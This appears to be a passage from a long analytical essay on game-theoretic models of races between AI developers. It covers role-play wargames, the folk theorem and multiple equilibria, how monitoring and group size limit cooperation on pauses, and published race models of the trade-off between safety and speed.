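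In these games the list of players changed. The Chinese government and its technology company often acted as one, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. American companies cooperated with their government less reliably and were more likely to act without its knowledge. Late in the game, China often nationalised its company, while American companies joined public-private partnerships in which they tended to keep the final decision on deployment. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, somebody usually broke it.

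Elections were especially disruptive. When the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other teams could no longer rely on earlier agreements. In 2025, Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* that race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that he was seeing this at the time. The games support that claim less strongly than they seem to. They took place mostly in Britain or online, with seven in the United States, and the facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's. The pattern may partly reflect what people interested in AI risk expect a Republican president to do.

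Gruetzemacher and colleagues are frank about such problems, and they say unknown unknowns are difficult to model. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped write the study, and they acknowledge "pushing narratives in particular directions". Their participants were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. Startups appear only as outside shocks, although they were producing some of the best systems. The designers included Microsoft mainly because it had invested in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last.

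Role-play therefore avoids part of the difficulty, but its findings still depend, to varying degrees, on the facilitators' assumptions. Governments usually reacted too slowly to new technology, but the designers had built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also made technical progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, though later events made that pace look more realistic. Findings that go against the setup, such as the Chinese teams' decision to merge, deserve more weight. So does the finding that no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well. However, the game's rules for winning may have encouraged teams to go ahead.

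The facilitators' reason for using so few teams has the same weakness. In early versions they added other actors and found that those without advanced research capacity or the power to regulate it rarely affected the outcome. But the facilitators decided what such actors could achieve, so this is poor evidence that newcomers wouldn't matter in reality.

The companies in the game also changed over time. The 2024 study gives Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent as examples, while Axios mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek a year later. The designers seem to have added the newcomers once they had become important, which is also when an analyst with a payoff table would have added them. Players who can try anything may well discover an alliance or a tactic that no modeller would have written down, but someone else still has to decide which players to include.

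## Why many players usually leave many equilibria

Even an analyst with the right list of players may be unable to predict much because the game has too many equilibria. Most of the race models so far had two players and one or two equilibria. Adding players can multiply the equilibria very quickly, but the number can also fall if there are enough players and nobody can see clearly what each one is doing.

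### Fifty-seven equilibria for eight developers

Suppose eight AI developers each decide whether to pause work on their most advanced systems. If at least five pause, all eight gain 3, whether or not they paused. Pausing reduces a developer's payoff by 1.

It is an equilibrium for nobody to pause, because a developer that paused alone would lose 1 and gain nothing. It is also an equilibrium for exactly five to pause. Each of the five gets 2 and would get 0 by resuming, because only four would be left, while the other three get 3 and would get 2 by joining. No other number of pausers is an equilibrium. With one to four, each pauser loses 1 and could avoid that by resuming, and with six or more, any pauser could resume and get 3 instead of 2.

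There are 56 ways to choose five developers out of eight, so the game has 57 pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which nobody chooses at random. If two more developers enter and five pauses are still enough, the game has 253 pure equilibria.

| Developers | Pauses needed | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 | 57 |
| 10 | 5 | 253 |
| 20 | 5 | 15,505 |

These numbers exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants to know whether a pause will happen, because in every row either five developers pause or none do. But it matters which five pause if some developers are more dangerous than others. It also matters to the developers themselves, because those that carry on get 3 and those that pause get 2. Each therefore has a reason to hold out and hope that five others will pause, and the payoffs don't determine which developers give way.

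The developers can't easily leave the choice of who pauses to chance either. A developer's own pause makes a difference only if exactly four of the other seven pause. Pausing lowers its payoff by 1 and raises it by 3 if the pause makes a difference, so the chance of that must be at least one third. If every developer pauses with the same probability, the chance peaks at about 29%, when that probability is 4/7. The only equilibrium in which all eight behave alike is therefore one in which nobody pauses. With six developers, the chance could reach 41%, so they could pause at random in equilibrium. Adding developers thus creates more equilibria in which some pause, but makes it harder to reach any of them without agreeing who will pause.

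The number of equilibria also depends on the developers being interchangeable. If pausing costs three of them 4 instead of 1, those three will never pause, so a successful pause needs all five of the others, and only two equilibria remain. If it costs four of them 4, the only equilibrium is for nobody to pause. Knowing more about each developer's payoffs can therefore rule out many equilibria.

### What repetition adds

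Now suppose the developers make this choice every year and can see who paused. Any group of five or more can pause permanently if its members understand that nobody will ever pause again once one of them resumes. In a group of six or more, a member gets 2 a year from pausing. If it resumes, it gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. The pause therefore holds if 2 / (1 − δ) is at least 3, so the discount factor δ only has to be one third or higher.

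There are 93 such groups, which makes 94 equilibria including the one in which nobody pauses. This count excludes arrangements in which the developers take turns. If five pause each year and the developers share the turns equally, each averages about 2.4 a year.

The general version of this result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew an early form of it before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who discount the future and make only threats they would be willing to carry out. It covers any list of average payoffs that the players could produce with some combination of actions and that gives each player more than its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. If the players are patient enough,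 some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those averages. In the pause game the minmax payoff is 0, because a developer can always carry on. Almost any way of sharing the benefits and burdens of a pause is therefore possible in equilibrium, including very unfair ones.

With two players, the theorem needs no further condition. With three or more, Fudenberg and Maskin add that the set of possible payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players. In practice, this means that it must be possible to treat players differently. The condition matters because punishing a defector often hurts the punishers too. In the proof, the other players hold a defector to its minmax payoff long enough to wipe out its gain. Each punisher then receives a small permanent bonus that the defector doesn't get.

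They give an example in which the condition fails. Three players each choose one of two options, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no equilibrium with credible threats gives them an average below one quarter, however patient they are. There is always an option that at least two players each choose with probability one half or more, so the third can choose it too and all three will match at least a quarter of the time. Since all three always receive the same payoff, the group can't reward a punisher without also rewarding the player being punished. Every average between one quarter and 1 is still possible.

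The pause game meets the condition, because a developer that carries on while the other seven pause raises its own payoff and nobody else's. In games about AI, players probably rarely have only common interests. For example, governments may all fear the same catastrophe, but each would rather be the one that wins.

A known last round doesn't necessarily reduce the number of equilibria. It prevents cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because that game has only one equilibrium when played once, so the players can't use the final round to reward or punish earlier choices. The pause game has many equilibria, so they can. Suppose it lasts two years and all eight developers plan to pause in the first. If they all do, five named developers pause in the second year; otherwise, nobody does. A developer that doesn't pause in the first year gains 1 that year and loses at least 2 in the second, so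 the plan is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least one half.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a little doubt about whether the other players are rational can bring back the other equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin consider long games with a fixed end in which each player has a small chance of being irrational in a particular way, such as cooperating until somebody defects. Rational players then have a reason to cooperate for most of the game. With two players, a modeller can obtain any outcome of the endless game by choosing the right kind of irrationality, however unlikely it is, if the game is long enough. With more players, Fudenberg and Maskin show this for payoffs better than those of a one-shot equilibrium. So assuming that an AI race will end by a certain date does not necessarily narrow the prediction, which may depend on exactly what the players suspect about each other.

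### Letting the state change

A stochastic game allows circumstances to change, but this doesn't by itself remove the extra equilibria. Suppose the eight developers are in one of two states, before or after a serious AI accident, and chance alone decides when they move between them. If the payoffs are the same in both states, each has 57 equilibria. Since today's choices can't affect tomorrow's state, any equilibrium in one state can be combined with any in the other, which gives 57 × 57 = 3,249 Markov perfect equilibria. The Markov restriction rules out the threat never to pause again, but the developers can still expect different things in different states.

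Even a game with two players can have many equilibria. In the two-country race with c = 2, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. If technology passes through ten levels whatever the countries do, and they play that game at each level, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 Markov perfect equilibria in which neither country randomises.

When actions do affect the next state, the equilibria are much harder to count. David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues tried to count them in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (2010), using a model in which two firms' costs fall as they gain experience and rise again as they forget. For some parameter values, they found as many as nine Markov perfect equilibria, which can differ in whether one firm comes to dominate the industry. Two analysts who agree on every parameter could therefore still disagree about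 whether one firm will dominate.

If players can also respond to past behaviour, the folk theorem holds again. Prajit Dutta proved a version for stochastic games in 1995, and *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2011) extended the result to players who see the state but only noisy public signals of each other's actions. The extended theorem applies when the payoffs available to very patient players don't depend on the starting state, as happens, for instance, when the game can get from any state to any other whatever rule the players use to choose their actions in each state. The signals and changes in the state must also give enough information about what the players did.

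An industry in which firms gain and lose ground may satisfy the first requirement. A race to AGI probably doesn't, because nobody can return to the time before AGI, and a lead at that point could last forever. The theorem may therefore not apply to such a race, but there may still be more than one equilibrium. In Abraham and colleagues' model of a multi-period race, permanent acceleration and caution backed by grim trigger can both be equilibria, even though AGI ends the game.

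### When nobody's defection stands out

All these threats depend on players noticing a defection. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows how much this matters in a large group. In one example, players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player's payoff is the fraction of players who cooperate, minus a fixed amount if that player cooperates. After each round, everyone learns whether anybody defected, but not who. If nobody makes mistakes, this one piece of information can sustain cooperation among ten players or ten thousand.

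Now suppose that each player does the opposite of what it intends 2% of the time.

| Players | Chance of an alarm if all intend to cooperate | Chance of an alarm if one intends to defect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 98% |
| 30 | 45% | 99% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 99.995% |

With eight players, a deliberate defection makes the alarm much more likely to sound. With 300, the alarm sounds in almost every round anyway, so defecting adds little to the risk. If cooperating costs one half, the discount factor is 0.9 and the first alarm ends cooperation for good, cooperation is an equilibrium for at most 30 players. Greater patience raises this limit only slightly. No discount factor is high enough for 36 players to cooperate in this way, because an honest mistake will soon end their cooperation even if nobody defects deliberately.

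Part of the trouble is that the alarm doesn't show who defected. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that sufficiently patient players can still reach any of the usual payoffs when they see only noisy signals. Their main condition is that a defection by one player must affect the signals differently from a defection by another. The alarm doesn't meet this condition because it responds the same way whoever defects.

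That theorem holds the group's size fixed while its members become more and more patient. Edward Green in 1980 and Hamid Sabourian in 1990 instead kept patience fixed and let the group grow. Sugaya and Wolitzky summarise this line of work as showing that, under certain conditions, play becomes approximately myopic, meaning players behave almost as if each round were the only one. The two results don't conflict, but neither shows how patient a group of a given size has to be.

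### How patience, numbers and monitoring trade off

Sugaya and Wolitzky let all three vary at once. Let N be the number of players and C the channel capacity of the monitoring, which is the most that one round's signal can reveal about what individual players did. A signal with only two possible values has a low capacity, and a report on every player has a high one. Cooperation is impossible if

(1 − δ)N / C

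is very large. If a group grows from 8 to 80 with the same monitoring, a discount factor of 0.9 would have to rise to 0.99 to keep this ratio constant. Alternatively, the monitoring would have to provide ten times as much information.

They also give a limit that applies to a group of any size. Averaged over all players, what a player could gain in a single round by departing from the equilibrium can't be more than

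k × √( δ / (1 − δ) × C / N ),

where k depends on the range of the payoffs and on how often players make mistakes. If this limit is close to zero, the equilibrium can't ask players to give up much in any round for the sake of later ones.

The square root comes from how a group uses evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, had already worked out how far discounting and monitoring limit players' incentives. Patient players can judge each other on a long record, but a longer record also contains more honest mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a review has to come about every hundred rounds to matter much to the players. Random variation over a hundred rounds is on the order of ten, the square root of a hundred, so a single defection will change the review's result roughly one time in ten.

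In the alarm example, this limit rules out full cooperation for groups of about 450 or more when the discount factor is 0.9, whatever strategies the players use. Grim trigger already fails at 31 players. For group sizes in between, a cleverer strategy might work, but the limit can't be used to determine whether one exists. It is therefore more useful for estimating how quickly the requirements grow than for finding the exact size at which cooperation breaks down, and it is of little use for analyzing a contest between eight companies.

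The effect of group size also depends on what players can observe. If everyone sees only a total, such as a market price or the amount of fish left in a lake, C stays roughly the same as players join. Patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), must then rise at least in proportion to the number of players. But if each player generates its own record, as sellers do on eBay, C grows with the group, and a larger group needn't require more patience. For AI, a measure of worldwide progress would provide only a total, and inspections of each developer's data centres would provide individual records.

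Sugaya and Wolitzky consider random audits, in which inspectors check only some of the players each round. Every player is equally likely to be checked, and the results are public. Under some further conditions, a folk theorem holds if (1 − δ)N log(N) / C is close to zero. This differs from the condition for impossibility only by a factor of log(N), which is about 2 for eight players and 7 for a thousand. So no other monitoring system with the same capacity could do much better.

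Who gets punished matters even more. If the players can respond to bad results only with something that affects everyone, such as a price war, they can sustain cooperation only if 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large compared with the size of the group, which is unrealistic for a large group. The group would set a standard and punish everyone if too few players appeared to cooperate. In a large group, one player's choice rarely decides whether the group meets the standard. If the standard is so lenient that the group almost never fails, a single defection is even less likely to trigger the punishment, so the punishment would have to be enormous to deter it.

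Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast this with a cartel of more than 7,000 Quebec maple syrup producers that accounts for over 90% of Canadian production. The cartel monitors its members' sales, and it can search rule-breakers' premises, impound their syrup, fine them and ultimately have their farms seized. It doesn't threaten to flood the market if somebody cheats. The case fits the theory, but one cartel with government backing is weak evidence for it. They say more systematic evidence would be valuable and suggest testing their prediction that targeted penalties work much better than collective ones in large groups, even when information is scarce. They do cite an experiment by Camera, Casari and Bigoni in which larger groups cooperated less.

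The pause among eight developers relied on a collective threat that a single violation would end it for everyone. Such a threat works when there are few developers and everybody can see what they do. An agreement among hundreds would probably need penalties that fall only on the violator.

The theory also assumes that players make mistakes independently. If a change in the market pushed all developers to break their promises at once, the limit would no longer tighten as the group grew.

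### From many equilibria to one

Poor monitoring removes only the equilibria that depend on what players will do later. It leaves the equilibria of a single round, and there may be one or many of these. In a prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection remains. In the pause game, all 57 one-year equilibria remain, because none of them relies on a developer holding back for fear of punishment. They remain equilibria even if each developer does the opposite of what it intends 2% of the time.

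That changes if the group becomes much larger. Suppose there are 800 developers, the benefit of 3 requires 500 of them to pause, and each still makes a mistake 2% of the time. Without mistakes, the number of pure equilibria would have more than 200 digits. But mistakes make the number of developers that actually pause vary by about four in either direction, so the chance that any one developer's pause is decisive is never more than about 10%. Pausing is worthwhile only if that chance is at least one third. Every equilibrium in which anyone intends to pause therefore disappears, leaving only the one in which nobody does.

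Adding players therefore increases the number of possible outcomes as long as each player's choice can still change either the result or what the others do next. Once the group is so large and the monitoring so poor that one player's choice changes neither, adding players eliminates cooperative outcomes. If advanced AI became cheap enough for hundreds of developers to build, a pause might go from being one of many possible outcomes to being impossible, unless somebody audited each developer and penalised those that broke the pause.

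## What can be concluded when there are several equilibria

An analyst who finds 57 equilibria can add an assumption that picks one, or look for conclusions that hold in all of them. The assumption gives a sharper prediction, but it can be wrong about the players even when the payoffs are right.

### Picking one equilibrium

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people coordinate on whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. He asked people in New Haven where and when they would meet somebody in New York if they couldn't communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

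Payoffs alone can't show that people would choose to meet at Grand Central, because any other meeting place would do just as well. The analyst also has to know what the players have in common, which can change over decades. Grand Central was an obvious choice for people whose trains from New Haven arrived there. If a pause needs five of eight developers, the five largest might stand out, but so might the five in one country, and with two obvious groups neither is a focal point.

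John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a theory that selects an equilibrium from the payoffs alone, and their 1988 book used two criteria. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that is better for everybody, while risk dominance favours the one that is safer for players who don't know what the others will do. The two-country race with c = 2 is a stag hunt in which these criteria favour different equilibria.

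| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 2.4, 5.6 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 5.6, 2.4 | 4, 4 |

Mutual caution is payoff-dominant, because it gives each country 6, while mutual acceleration gives each 4. But mutual acceleration is risk-dominant, because a country that thinks its rival is equally likely to do either expects 4.8 from acceleration and 4.2 from caution. Equivalently, a country loses 1.6 if it alone leaves mutual acceleration, but only 0.4 if it alone leaves mutual caution.

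In general, a player loses c − 1.6 by leaving mutual caution and 1.6 by leaving mutual acceleration. Mutual caution therefore becomes risk-dominant when c exceeds 3.2, twice the level above which it is an equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, so their theory predicts caution at c = 2. Harsanyi later changed his mind and proposed a theory based on risk dominance, which predicts acceleration in the same game.

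Experiments suggest that the number of players matters too. In a 1990 study by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, people chose effort levels from 1 to 7, and the lowest choice in the group limited everyone's reward. Groups of about 15 fell to the lowest level within a few rounds, while most pairs that stayed together reached the highest. A rule that works for two governments may therefore fail for fifteen companies.

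### A little doubt about the payoffs

In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome. In what they called a global game, each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs.

Suppose two governments estimate c separately, with small errors. A government whose estimate is clearly below 1.6 accelerates whatever its rival does. A government whose estimate is around 1.6 thinks its rival's is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees at least a roughly even chance that the rival will accelerate. At those odds it accelerates too. A government with a slightly higher estimate can then reason the same way about rivals just below it, and so on up to c = 3.2, where caution becomes the best reply to even odds. Mutual caution is therefore no longer an equilibrium at c = 3, although both governments are sure that c is well above 1.6.

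An equivalent argument from the other end would need a c high enough that a government would be cautious even against an accelerating rival. This race has no such value, so mutual acceleration is still possible at c = 20. In Roussel and colleagues' game between equal states, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does once the cost of catastrophe, C, exceeds 8.9. The argument therefore works from both ends in that game, and the two directions meet at a C of about 2.9 on the payoffs used earlier. With small private errors, the states race below that value and pause above it. This result is much more hopeful than the slow adjustment described earlier, in which two racing states didn't pause until C reached 8.9.

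The result depends on players having separate information. If both governments rely mainly on the same published safety tests, each can predict what the other believes, and several equilibria can return. They can also return when players face the choice repeatedly and learn from earlier rounds, as George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan showed in 2007 for games in which players decide whether to attack a regime. Over several decades, governments would have both published tests and earlier rounds to learn from.

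### Waiting for mistakes

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, used mistakes to select among equilibria. In their models, players usually choose a best reply to what others did recently, but occasionally make a mistake and choose something else. If enough players do so at once, the group moves to another equilibrium. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the group still spends a substantial share of its time there in the long run as mistakes become extremely rare. In games with two players and two choices, such as this stag hunt, the stochastically stable equilibrium is usually the risk-dominant one.

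To see how long this can take, suppose a group of developers plays the c = 2 game once a year in random pairs. Each developer intends to be cautious if at least 80% of the group was cautious the year before, but there is a small probability that it does the opposite of what it intends.

| Developers | Chance of a mistake | Mistakes needed to end caution | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 2 | 17 years |
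| 8 | 1% | 2 | 370 years |
| 20 | 5% | 5 | 390 years |
| 20 | 1% | 5 | 730,000 years |

The theory correctly predicts acceleration in the long run in every row. With eight developers and a 5% chance of a mistake, returning from acceleration to caution would require seven simultaneous mistakes, which would take about 170 million years. But a group of twenty that starts cautious and rarely makes mistakes will almost certainly stay cautious for any period a government could plan for. If c rises above 3.2 during that time, the long-run prediction changes to caution before the group has moved to acceleration.

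Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the process can be much faster if players respond only to a few neighbours, because a small cluster of mistakes can then spread. James Bergin and Barton Lipman (1996) proved that a modeller who lets the probability of mistakes vary between situations can make any strict equilibrium (one in which a player loses by deviating alone) stochastically stable. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to AI, because developers probably make more mistakes in a frantic race than during a calm pause.

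### Conclusions that need no selection

An analyst can sometimes draw conclusions without a rule for selecting one equilibrium. In 1990 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied games with strategic complementarities, in which each player wants to do more of something when the others do more of it. Such a game has a highest and a lowest equilibrium, with all the others in between. If a change gives every player a reason to do more, neither the highest nor the lowest equilibrium can fall. Players who learn from each other's behaviour also end up between these two equilibria, provided the game stays the same for long enough.

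In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state has more reason to pause if its rival pauses. A higher C also makes pausing more attractive whatever the rival does. Raising C therefore can't make either the most cautious or the most reckless equilibrium less cautious.

The effect of lowering the risk from racing from 15% to 5%, by contrast, depends on C. At C = 2, it leaves the race as the only equilibrium, while at C = 6 it leaves only the mutual pause. So to tell whether safer methods would help, an analyst must know roughly how bad the governments think a catastrophe would be.

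Even when both extremes move the same way, the players might not, because they could start at the most reckless equilibrium and end at the most cautious, or the reverse. An analyst can rule this out only if the old and new ranges don't overlap. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, one set of values puts the lower and upper limits on technology at 1.9 and 3.5, and doubling the risk of disaster at every level moves them to about 0.9 and 1.7. The new upper limit is below the old lower one, so the firms stop sooner whichever equilibrium they were in before. Raising the risk by only a quarter gives limits of 1.6 and 2.9. This range overlaps with the old one, so the limits alone don't guarantee an earlier stop.

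Fiercer competition for market share is harder to assess in the same model. It always raises the upper limit, but the lower limit first rises and then falls, because a firm that is far ahead soon has almost the whole market and gains little by extending its lead.

### When players respond to averages

With thousands of players, an analyst can often simplify the game by assuming that no player tracks any particular rival. In 2008, Gabriel Weintraub, Lanier Benkard and Benjamin Van Roy developed this idea for industries that change over time. In their "oblivious equilibrium", each firm considers only its own position and the long-run average state of the industry. If there are ten firms with ten possible positions each, a firm needs a plan for ten situations instead of hundreds of thousands.

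The approximation works because luck averages out across many firms. If each of a thousand firms has a 50% chance of a breakthrough, the share that succeeds typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points around one half. With four firms it varies by 25 points, so each firm will want to know which rivals succeeded. Besides a large number of firms, Weintraub and colleagues require that no firm is likely to become so dominant that its fortunes change the whole market.

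Mathematicians developed a related approach, mean-field games, from 2006 onwards. This approach makes the calculations manageable by treating the players as a continuous crowd in which each person responds to the distribution of everyone else. Roughly speaking, there is only one equilibrium if players prefer to avoid the crowd, but there may be several if they prefer to follow it.

The leading AI developers don't fit these assumptions well, because there are only a few of them, they follow each other's releases closely, and one company's breakthrough can change what all the others do. The approximation is more plausible for the thousands of businesses deciding whether to adopt AI. Benkard, Weintraub and Przemyslaw Jeziorski later developed a version in which firms track a few dominant rivals individually and treat the rest as an average, which seems closer to the AI industry as a whole.

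### Adding teams to a race

Researchers have also built models of AI development in which the number of developers is a parameter. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) describes a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

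A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The enmity e runs from 0, if the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that differences in skill matter more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. Its gain is therefore εes/μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

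s = μ / (en), and a risk of disaster of 1 − μ / (en),

as long as μ is below en. Above that, the teams choose full safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the advantage of edging ahead stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when e = 0.5:

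| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams reduce the risk in one case, when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and with more teams in the race, the winner is less likely to be a weak one. Armstrong and colleagues still prefer merging teams to splitting them up, because splitting would help only in special circumstances and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

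### Is that equilibrium the only one?

When teams don't know each other's capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which all teams follow the same rule. They don't prove that no other kind exists. Two completely uninformed teams can't have a pure equilibrium in which one is more careful than the other. The less careful team would win more often, so it would have more to gain from reducing the risk of a disaster. It would also gain less by winning, because its AI would be the more dangerous one. It would therefore have a stronger reason than its rival to become more careful, so the two couldn't both be making their best choice.

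When capabilities are public and e is below 1, there are many equilibria. Suppose e = 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.3 above the second team's. In Armstrong and colleagues' equilibrium, the leader's safety is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, the highest level at which the second team has no reason to undercut it. But if the leader wins ties, any level from 0.3 to 0.6 can be an equilibrium.

For instance, the leader might choose a safety level of 0.4 and the second team 0.1, so that they tie. The leader would lose the race if it were any safer. The second team could win by going just below 0.1, but its expected payoff would then be only about 0.1, compared with 0.2 from letting the leader win. This equilibrium is less plausible than the published one, because the second team chooses a safety level it would regret if it won. But it shows that the published formula gives the lowest risk in the range.

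The conclusion about extra teams can still hold when there are several equilibria. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, depending on the equilibrium, the risk is between 73% and 87% for two teams and between 87% and 93% for five. Five teams are therefore at least as dangerous as two, whichever equilibria occur.

The assumption about who joins matters more. New teams draw their capabilities from the same distribution as existing ones, so on average they narrow the gap between the two leaders. When capabilities are public, a newcomer well behind both leaders has no effect, because the leader's safety depends only on the gap between the top two. A newcomer far ahead can make the race safer. If the top two teams are 0.1 apart and a third arrives 0.4 ahead of the current leader, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in Armstrong and colleagues' equilibrium. An analyst who knows which company is about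 to enter should therefore look at its capability before applying the general result.

### Entry and the balance between speed and safety

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the research, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter.

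A simpler example shows how this can lead firms to race for something with negative expected value. Suppose each of n firms spends a share x of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of reaching AGI first is its share of all the spending on speed, and its AGI causes doom with probability x. The first firm to reach AGI gains 1 if the AGI is safe, but if it causes doom, every firm loses 1, including any that stayed out of the race. In equilibrium, each firm sets x at (n − 1) / (3n − 1).

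| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of doom | Expected value of AGI to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

The critical market size in this example is three. In a race between five firms, each expects to lose 0.14. A firm that stayed out would expect to lose 0.29, because the others would still create the danger and it would have no chance of the prize. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author of the paper, gives the same explanation in the article: since a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

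The threshold depends on the payoffs, and a race can have negative expected value with only two players, as in Tan's model, so an industry with few firms is not necessarily safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' threshold is more useful for judging policy, because giving each firm more resources, some of which go to safety, lowers the risk of doom only when the number of firms is below it. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

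### What happens if nobody has to race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write about how policy affects "the equilibrium allocation between speed and safety", which implies there is only one. The numerical example does have a single pure equilibrium. All firms must choose the same x, and they can't all stay out, because a lone developer that was careful enough would expect to gain.

Now suppose AGI brings a 60% risk of doom however careful its developer is, and spending on speed raises the total risk to 0.6 + 0.4x, where x is the share spent on speed. A lone developer would get at most 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so nobody racing is an equilibrium. Everyone racing, with the same shares spent on speed as before, is still an equilibrium because no firm can remove the danger by staying out alone.

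More firms still mean more risk if firms race both before and after new ones enter. But ten firms that all expect restraint are safer than two that expect a race. So the general claim that more developers mean more risk requires an assumption about which equilibrium occurs, or an assumption that AGI is safe enough that somebody would always want to build it.

Strategic complementarities can allow some conclusions even when the number of race equilibria is unknown. According to the article, if a firm commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In the original two-firm example, if one firm commits to spending 10% on speed, the other's best reply falls from 20% to about 15%. Both firms gain, and the committing firm's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22. If firms always respond this way and entry gives each a reason to spend more on speed, Milgrom and Roberts' result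 implies that entry can't lower spending on speed in either the fastest or the slowest equilibrium.

Even then, the newcomers' aims matter. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a government project that puts safety first could improve outcomes, partly because private firms would respond by being more careful. The risk could then fall even though the number of developers would rise. The University of Chicago article mentions a similar effort in Switzerland. The outcome could also change if firms shared their safety research. A newcomer would then add to everyone's safety, although each firm might contribute less in the hope that others would do more.

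Fudenberg and Koh point out that these models with many firms are static, so firms can't observe each other and respond. When firms can see immediately that a rival has stopped, the upper limit on technology also applies with more than two firms. If their market-share formula is extended to n firms, the limit rises from 3.5 with two firms to 4.3 with five, and never exceeds 4.7. More firms could therefore still take the technology further, but the effect levels off.

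*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that each decide whether to deploy an AI system now or test it privately and wait. A firm can withdraw a deployed system that turns out to be unsafe. Deploying first gains market share, which can cause a race to the bottom. This race may be the only equilibrium or one of several, with each firm deploying early because it fears missing out. Competition can also make firms too slow.

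When the two systems have similar flaws, though, one firm's early deployment also shows its rival whether the technology is safe. Each firm may then wait for the other to try first, even though their joint profits would be highest if both deployed early. For a given first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues find that firms deploy too early when the technology is fairly likely to be safe and too late when it is riskier. When the risk is higher still, neither deploys early, which is also best for their joint profits. It is crucial here that firms can withdraw an unsafe system, because a firm can't learn much from a rival's mistake if the mistake destroys them both.

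## Whether play settles before the game changes

Players can sometimes reason their way to an equilibrium, as in the two-country race with c = 1. Otherwise, they usually have to learn it from experience, which takes time. Over several decades, their payoffs or rivals may change before they finish learning.

### Learning without knowing what rivals want

Suppose a developer chooses each month whether to comply with a safety agreement or cheat, and an inspector chooses whether to visit. If the developer cheats, it gains 1 if the inspector stays away and loses 3 if the inspector visits. The inspector loses 1 by visiting but prevents a harm of 4 if the developer is cheating. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, with the developer cheating a quarter of the time and the inspector visiting a quarter of the time.

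If the developer and the inspector each respond only to what the other did last month, they never reach equilibrium. The developer cheats after a month without a visit, the inspector starts visiting, the developer goes back to complying, and the inspector stops visiting. The cycle repeats every four months, and the developer cheats half the time, twice as often as in equilibrium.

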